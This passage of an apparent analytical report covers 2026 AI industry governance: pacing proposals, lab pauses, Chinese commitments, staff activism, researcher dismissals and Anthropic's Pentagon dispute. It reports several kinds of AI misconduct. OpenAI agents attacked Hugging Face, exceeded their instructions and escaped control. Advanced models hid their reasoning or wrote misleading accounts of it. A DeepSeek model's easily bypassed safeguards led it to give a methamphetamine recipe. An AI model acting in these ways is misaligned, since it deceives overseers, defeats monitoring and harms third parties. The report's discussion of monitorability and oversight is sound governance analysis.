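Coordination on pace, Amodei's second step, is only a proposal so far. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, and a conditional follower would see the problem the same way. But Constantin points out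 that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set limits. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks, including cyberattacks, without improving its text prediction, so a company could stay within an agreed limit while its agents became more dangerous. OpenAI also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which seems more relevant but is harder to measure.

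### Why the companies held back

An ethos could explain the pauses, but so could fear of lawsuits, concern for reputation or preparations for a share sale. The timing helps a little in distinguishing between these explanations.

California didn't sue OpenAI until 16 November, well after the pauses, but the threat of a lawsuit could have caused them. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already examining both OpenAI and Anthropic in September. Any company whose agents break into another's systems can expect legal trouble.

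The fines alone would be small for OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 violations and fined both named OpenAI entities for each, the total would be $400,000, about five minutes' revenue for a company earning $40 billion a year. A court might count violations very differently. It could also order OpenAI to give up profits or change how it tests models, which could cost far more. So liability probably had some influence, mainly because OpenAI risked losing control over its own research.

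Reputation explains why the companies announced their pauses, but it less clearly explains why they paused. Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts after refusing the Pentagon's terms, and some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. This happened days after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Customers evidently rewarded a dramatic public stand and either didn't notice the weaker safety policy or didn't care. A company that wanted only to please customers would have little reason to stop training runs they never see.

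Business customers might care more. An agent that exceeds its instructions could delete a client's files or attack the client's suppliers, and GPT-6.1 Astra had already exceeded its instructions. Withholding a product that doesn't do what it should is ordinary commercial prudence, so the shelving is among the weakest evidence for an ethos from the decisions made in 2026, though it may well have been one of the most expensive of them.

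The planned share sale does not explain much, because it could have pushed OpenAI towards either more caution or less. Investors would dislike another Hugging Face attack shortly before or after buying shares, but they would also dislike slower growth. The Financial Times' report on the Preparedness team suggests that the sale encouraged OpenAI to cut back its safety organisation.

That leaves ethos, along with fear of disaster, which can have some of the same effects. The strongest evidence for these is OpenAI's September pause, because it began with a failure inside one training run and extended far beyond that run. OpenAI also made the failure public. But by then officials and journalists were watching the company closely, and concealing another escape could have been disastrous if anyone had found out. Concern for safety and the company's self-interest would probably have favored the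 same response.

The most plausible explanation is that, after the accidents, these motives favored the same course. Before July, many people at both companies presumably already wanted to be careful, but delay was certain to put their companies at a disadvantage, while the danger was still hypothetical. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", made the danger concrete, as Three Mile Island had for nuclear utilities.

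It also exposed each company to the consequences of the others' failures. OpenAI complained in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic now has a greater stake in what happens at OpenAI, because another attack could bring regulation on both.

A better test of developers' shared norms would be a pause that began without a public accident, while a rival was ahead. OpenAI's decision to slow its next model in August came closest because the company's own tests prompted it, but it came only weeks after the Hugging Face incident. There is no public record of either company making a comparable decision in a year without such an incident, though an unannounced delay would not appear in that record.

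### The Chinese commitments

All the restraint described so far came from two American companies, and it did not bind their Chinese competitors. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the commitments that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that signed in Seoul.

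Some of the wording is identical. Both sets of companies promised to test their models for severe threats by attacking them, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to make parts of their organisations responsible for safety. Singer thinks the Chinese text drew directly on the Seoul one. The Chinese text is more detailed on data security and on models that anyone can download, which matters because DeepSeek publishes its models this way.

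The most important difference is that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, meaning dangerous capabilities that a company should not allow without adequate safeguards, and on what the company will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese commitments have no equivalent, so a company could keep every promise about testing and openness without having to delay a model. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to encourage AI to help the economy.

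The pressure also comes from a different source. A government-guided industry alliance led the Chinese effort, and a think tank under the industry ministry announced it. The alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so these commitments may also become law. That could make them more effective than any Western company's voluntary promises. But companies would then be obeying the state, as they do when they publish a framework to satisfy a regulator, rather than following a professional norm.

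Like the Asilomar vote, signing may still have taught Chinese developers that their peers think they ought to be careful. Singer wrote only a month after the signing and could not say whether the companies had complied. He mentioned that the safeguards on an earlier DeepSeek model were easy to bypass, and that the model had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine.

So far, the commitments have spread the wording of the norm much further than the norm itself. This matters because OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's new policy both make the company's caution depend on what its rivals do. DeepSeek has promised to look for dangers but has not said what danger would make it stop, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can count on it to join them in a pause.

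## Staff as enforcers: letters, resignations, dismissals and unions

Competitors have given AI companies little reason to keep their safety promises, but the companies' own researchers may be able to hold them to those promises. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies fear their staff will conclude they are "the bad guys", because that would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. If he is right, researchers who are hard to replace can enforce a norm by threatening to leave.

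Staff can enforce a norm only if enough of them care more about it than about the company's success. They have to act together, since a company can usually spare one person. Losing them has to hurt the company more than giving in would, and the company must not be able to silence the rest by punishing a few. Researchers also have to stay hard to replace.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

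OpenAI's staff have used this leverage with complete success once, against the board that was supposed to oversee the company. In November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* mentions later reporting that he had allegedly misled board members, including about whether one of them wanted another removed. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Altman returned within days, and *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that three board members who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats.

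The letter shows that a strong shared identity can work against oversight, because it helps people act together and they may well use that power to protect their leader. It doesn't show that OpenAI's staff cared little about safety. The board had explained its decision in a few vague sentences, and many signers probably thought they were saving the company's mission. They also had money at stake, because employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

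Four employees known for their concern about safety, including Leike and the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed the letter, though Leike also called on the board to resign. Refusing must have been uncomfortable when almost everyone else had signed, so the kind of social pressure that would enforce a safety norm instead helped the chief executive.

The threat was also unusually easy to make because the staff could have continued the same work together at Microsoft. Researchers who want to stop a dangerous project are in a weaker position. If they all move to a competitor, the project may move with them, and if they leave the industry, they give up careers few other employers can match.

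### The departures of 2024

Over the next few months, many of the staff most worried about advanced AI left OpenAI. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Sutskever and Leike followed in May. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. He said nobody had coordinated the departures and people were "individually giving up". OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial.

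Staff lose leverage when they resign one at a time instead of together. Suppose OpenAI's leaders would have changed course only if 20 safety researchers had threatened to resign together. The original 30 could have made that threat, but the 16 who remained could not, even if all of them were willing.

People who left were not necessarily free to say why. OpenAI's exit agreements included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and departing staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that he could speak. After journalists revealed these terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

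In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing staff promises not to criticise the company, and to give staff an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

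Two years later, DeepMind's contracts still barred researchers for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October 2026, made the clause public. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), DeepMind is now looking to amend it, including in existing contracts. At both companies, publicity seems to have achieved what private objections had not, but a company can give up a contract clause far more easily than a product launch.

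### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several rival companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers warned that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

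*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists some of the senior signers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), which copied the list that day, shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 (24%) were anonymous. Leike and two other safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 signed as Anthropic employees, so at least some of the departures moved people concerned about safety from one company to another.

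That evening Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared slightly later counts with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the totals include salespeople and office staff, and some employees may not have heard of the letter by then. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Even so, a far smaller share of OpenAI's staff signed than in 2023, when more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed the letter supporting Altman. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The company was by then more than ten times as large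 as in 2023.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said that its research pointed to the need for such tools, and OpenAI said that the world might eventually have to pace AI development. Staff therefore risked little by signing, so it is striking that almost a quarter withheld their names. Some may have wanted to protect their privacy or avoid online harassment. Others may have doubted that their employer would still approve in a year.

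In Bicchieri's terms, conditional followers could see from the letter that others like them worked at rival companies. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone, so survival depended on coordinating. His colleague Geoff Penington said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder. But the signers didn't say what they would do if their employers raced ahead anyway. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

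Some critics suspected the signers of advertising their products or seeking rules that would keep out competitors. Robert O'Callahan, who signed as a Google engineer, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. That seems likely for most signers, since an ordinary engineer gains little from regulatory capture, though executives can be sincere and still prefer rules that suit their company.

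Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter far too soft. He argued that if bridge engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement about it by praising better commutes. thezvi defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many important people to sign. Both points are fair, but the compromise left the letter without any rule for a company to break, so staff can't accuse an employer of violating it.

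Employees had asked the government to make coordination possible, but the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to agree on a pacing framework among themselves immediately, in a statement of 4 September from the New York State Assembly (2026).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He then read METR's August report on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and resigned publicly a few days later. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, he said he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. He also warned that some researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity, and this warning spread widely. Within days, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman agreed.

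Coxon's resignation probably made the subject harder to avoid, but it may have affected the timing of the pledges that followed more than the decision to make them. METR's report had alarmed many other people too, and Amodei had already signed the July letter.

Anthropic employed thousands of people and could carry on without Coxon. If the resignation did have an effect, it was because the public heard a warning from someone who had given up a job at a leading company to make it. One person can have that kind of influence alone, but later resignations are unlikely to get as much attention as the first.

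### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three researchers who had worked on the safety or alignment of its models. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had coined the term "pacing".

Much of what is known about the dispute comes from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by the Hindustan Times. The investigation traces the dispute to monitorability, or how far humans can follow what an AI system is doing by reading its intermediate reasoning. That summer, some AI workers were discussing new designs that would do more of this reasoning where nobody could read it. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni and others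 at OpenAI wrote a similar one in August.

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the article confused. The company began looking for the source of the leak, and its investigators suspected Greenblatt. They called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate, simultaneous meetings.

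| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply | OpenAI's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact with METR through channels the company had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the rules as they stood | Nobody had approved the use of Signal, but it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He had permission, removed company secrets and kept senior staff informed | The same comment about Signal |
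| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

On 8 October Korbak and two colleagues published a letter to the bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking to The Information and said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They worried that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. They urged OpenAI to let outside evaluators in as Altman had promised, preserve monitorability, and publish clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

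OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the researchers about monitorability. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

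Later reporting made it much clearer how the investigation began but left the main questions open. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. All three deny ever sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. According to Scripps News, Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, whereas OpenAI says the decision had nothing to do with their views.

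Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and different for each person. But an investigation that examines several people's phones and email could easily find different violations. OpenAI also had a real secret to protect. Anthropic, which gave METR far more access, also told its staff not to share model architectures. Still, a company looking for a leaker might decide too quickly that it had found one, particularly among employees who had been arguing with management.

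Both sides may also be sincere. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so the researchers could have believed they had permission for contacts that security staff regarded as a serious breach. The clear written rules the researchers requested would prevent such misunderstandings, whoever was right in this case.

Whatever the motive, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong are safest avoiding anything that looks similar.

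In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He was one of the few employees who had apparently not signed the letter supporting Altman. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his defence that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Having scarce skills did not protect any of these people. According to an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each. At $30 million each, losing three would cost a company $90 million, which a company earning $40 billion a year makes in less than a day. At the same rate, losing all 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would cost nearly $12 billion. That figure is too high, because most of them are not top researchers, but it shows why a company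 can afford to dismiss a few people and still fear losing a few hundred. Wang urged her former colleagues to take a stand, but the October reports mention no strike or joint resignation in response.

### Alarm about unreleased models

In November, employees' worries reached the press again, this time anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The sources also said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it.

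Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model so that it could improve security.

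Two dozen sources are a lot for one article but a tiny share of two companies with more than 15,000 staff, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Mills also did not say how many of the sources were employees. They may have wanted anonymity because the October dismissals frightened them, but people who describe secret models to journalists would probably want it anyway.

The article drew political attention. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's shares also fell below their IPO price, though other news could easily explain that.

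Staff become more important as enforcers if companies keep their best models to themselves. Customers can complain about a released product, and outside researchers can test it, but only employees and the evaluators a company admits can see how it uses an unreleased model. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI workers had raised concerns about security and monitoring before some of the company's agents escaped. If that is accurate, employees noticed the danger in time but lacked the power to make the company act.

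### Organising

The Astral Codex Ten essay proposes that worried employees stay and organise. They could form a union or a less formal group, perhaps with a milder name such as "research council". The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports people who are interested. Such a body could demand written reasons for dismissals, a deadline for admitting outside evaluators, or figures on how much computing power goes to safety. The essay also suggests that it could help executives by making their promises more believable, since someone inside the company would protest if they broke them.

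Its most ambitious idea is a pact between staff at different companies. Suppose OpenAI's leaders want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to read, because Anthropic might build one first. OpenAI's researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried it, and make the same promise in return. Each company would then have less reason to fear that the other would build one first. There is some precedent for such cooperation. Staff at rival companies supported Anthropic against the Pentagon in an earlier letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*.

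According to the essay, Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model. In the earlier worked example, a developer has five rivals, each 90% likely to be careful, so the chance that all five will be careful is 59%. A pact that made one rival certain to be careful would raise this only to 66%. If DeepSeek were certain to go fast, the chance would be zero with or without the pact. The pact's main value might therefore be as a template for a government agreement that covered all developers.

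US labour law would protect some of this activity. The National Labor Relations Act bars employers from punishing workers for acting together over their working conditions, even if there are only two of them and they have no union. Staff could reasonably argue that whistleblower protection, the size of safety teams and the automation of their own jobs are working conditions. A union that won a majority in a secret ballot could also require the company to negotiate.

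The protection has large gaps:

- Workers who strike over something other than their working conditions can lose their jobs for it. The essay doubts that even the end of the world would count, because it would harm everyone else as much as employees.
- The company can hire permanent replacements during an ordinary strike over pay or conditions, though strikers keep a right to return when a suitable job opens up.
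- The Act does not cover supervisors, who may include many of the senior researchers a company would most hate to lose.
- It generally doesn't protect people who disclose trade secrets, so it might not have helped the three researchers if OpenAI's account is correct.
- A company usually doesn't have to negotiate about which products it develops.
- Courts exempt unions from antitrust law only while they pursue workers' own interests and don't join employers in restricting competition. A pact that executives had quietly encouraged could fall outside the exemption.

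The essay replies that legal protection hardly matters when a company could not do without dozens of leading researchers and would face a public outcry if it dismissed them. This is plausible for a large group of well-known people. But a group has to start small, and in its first weeks its members would be about as vulnerable as the three whom OpenAI dismissed.

Few American technology workers have experience of unions. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical occupations belong to one, compared with about 10% elsewhere. High pay and share options also give technology workers a personal interest in their company's growth, as OpenAI's staff had in November 2023. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were especially devoted to their founder and mission, although some were interested in organising. This is one anonymous opinion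 from a competitor, but people whose shared ethos leads them to trust their leaders could be slow to organise against them.

The most advanced unionisation attempt is in London. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked a UK government body to arrange a ballot at Google DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By 1 December, Steinhorn had reported that the vote was coming soon. Reports differ on whether the union would represent about 1,000 or 1,200 people. A union official accused management of treating the staff's demands as a box-ticking exercise. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

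Much of the campaign concerns military uses of AI, and the organisers want a right to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind argues that the union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. UK law gives the company a strong case, because the compulsory recognition procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. Winning the ballot would therefore not by itself give researchers a say in what they build, though their union could put pressure on the company in other ways.

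New UK rules have made it easier for unions to recruit. ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* reports that Google will let Prospect meet its British employees in its offices and contact them online, under access rules that took effect on 30 October. Meta made a similar agreement covering 5,000 staff.

### The case for quitting

Some researchers think staying does more harm than good, because their work makes the company more capable and their presence may reassure outsiders that somebody careful is in charge. Salaries and colleagues also influence what people believe. Kokotajlo told Goldman that AI companies naturally conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race, because their incentives reward that conclusion. Someone who plans to stay until things get really bad may find their idea of "really bad" keeps changing, as it did for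 the engineers at NASA.

Quitting also lets people speak more freely and can attract attention, as Coxon's resignation did. But they can use that leverage only once. They lose their access to information, and the company can hire someone less worried. A credible threat to resign can therefore be more effective than a resignation, particularly if several people make it together and attach a specific demand. Astral Codex Ten recommends that people who decide to leave or report wrongdoing first get advice from Psst, a non-profit that helps technology workers with legal questions, including what whistleblower law covers.

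Liguori considered leaving DeepMind but stayed for another year to organise, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She helped arrange a demonstration and used her sick leave and holidays to stop work for a while. By the time she resigned, she had concluded that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike. She objected to military contracts, which Google defends, and thought talk of rogue AI distracted people from decisions executives were already making. Employees who object to military contracts and those who worry about rogue AI can still want the same thing, such as a right to refuse work or criticise the company.

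Whether to stay or resign depends partly on a person's position. An engineer whom the company could replace in a month has little leverage inside and may do more good by resigning publicly, if anyone will listen. The few people who understand a crucial part of a training run, or who have to approve a release, can accomplish much more by staying, if they are willing to refuse.

### How long the leverage lasts

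Researchers' power over AI companies depends on the companies needing them, and the companies are trying to automate their work. By June 2026, according to Anthropic research that Nolan describes, Claude was already writing most of the code the company added to its own systems. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted to unionise before companies could claim that AI had made them replaceable.

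Automation doesn't reduce staff leverage evenly. While AI can do most but not all research tasks, the people who do the rest may become more valuable, because the automated work can't proceed without them. Liguori argues that companies could not withstand a strike because systems such as Gemini and Claude need constant maintenance, and this may well be true now.

But the company also chooses which people it keeps. Suppose it needs all 1,000 of its researchers and 60% of them refuse to work on a dangerous model. The remaining 400 are too few, so the refusal works. If AI reduces the number it needs to 300, those 400 are enough, even though the same share refuses. Management could dismiss most of the objectors well before AI could do all the work, and far fewer people would then be able to notice and report a problem.

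Researchers have the most leverage while AI development still depends on them, but many may not agree to strike until the danger is obvious, and by then companies may need few of them. If their leverage is temporary, they would do better to use it to win lasting protections, such as a contractual right to refuse work or permanent access for outside evaluators, than to delay a single launch.

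## When a government opposes a developer's norm

In 2018 Google's staff pressured the company into adopting a written limit on its military work. The limit lasted less than seven years. The dispute was about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used software, some of it supplied by Google, to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. When employees learned of the contract, about 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to cancel it and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned.

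That June, Google announced that it would let the contract expire the following year. It also published principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity. The protest ended Google's role in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

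On 4 February 2025 Google removed both limits from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. No government had ordered the change. Google's competitors were already taking military work. OpenAI had dropped a general ban on military use a year earlier, Meta had opened its models to US defence agencies, and Anthropic had begun to supply them through Palantir. Any norm against all weapons work that American frontier developers may have shared was gone by 2025.

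### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. The fullest account of its dispute with the Pentagon is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

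In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. His defense of the limit on surveillance also included a claim about the law, which he said was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. A supplier knows better than anyone whether its product works, but it has no special authority over what surveillance the law should allow.

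The dispute then escalated quickly:

- On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the Defense Secretary now calls himself), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.
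- On 26 February Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- On 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

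Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a danger.

The Pentagon did have a practical worry that Anthropic might object to particular operations. An Anthropic executive had asked a military software contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that this was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to press articles that Anthropic gave the court. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use. But an officer planning the next operation might have wondered whether the company would object to that one.

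### OpenAI's deal and the staff letter

Hours after the talks failed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman had told his staff the day before that he shared Anthropic's two limits, yet the contract permits use for all lawful purposes, the wording Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says the contract also bars the Pentagon from using its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It says it can enforce these limits because its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved. After strong criticism, it announced an added clause saying the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

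OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract, and these rely heavily on existing rules. The clause on autonomous weapons, for example, applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at the time, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its policy. Even so, such a clause adds little to the law, and Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that the law had gaps. In a leaked memo to his staff, he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone.

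If OpenAI's limits are as strong as it claims, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restrictions it accepted from OpenAI on the same day, so something else must explain the punishment. If the limits are weaker, OpenAI took over work that Anthropic had refused on principle, much as military psychologists had replaced psychiatrists at Guantánamo. The published clauses suggest, but don't prove, that the limits are weaker than OpenAI claims.

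As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI circulated a letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse the same two uses. About 360 people had signed by 27 February, more than 300 of them from Google. By 2 March almost 900 had signed, including nearly 100 from OpenAI.

The signers described an assurance game almost exactly. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this could work only while none of them knew where the others stood. Their letter gave executives good evidence about what staff at rival companies wanted, but not about what rival executives would do. OpenAI's leaders made their deal on the day the letter became widely known, and more than half of the signatures came afterwards.

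OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and about four times as many of its employees signed it as had earlier signed the request to turn down a contract. Employees evidently find it harder to ask their employer to turn down a contract than to ask a government for help. Some did more than sign. In March, when OpenAI was already the Pentagon's supplier, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

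### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so two courts had to review the decision. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces lets the Secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, gives agencies across the government similar powers.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
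|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November | Blocked | In force for Pentagon contracts |

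On 26 March, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures before her, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. In August she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter the First Amendment protects, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If it did, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

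Lin rejected the government's argument that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. The Pentagon had used Claude under these restrictions for about two years without describing the company as a risk, and Hegseth made his threat only after the disagreement had reached the press. The Pentagon's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

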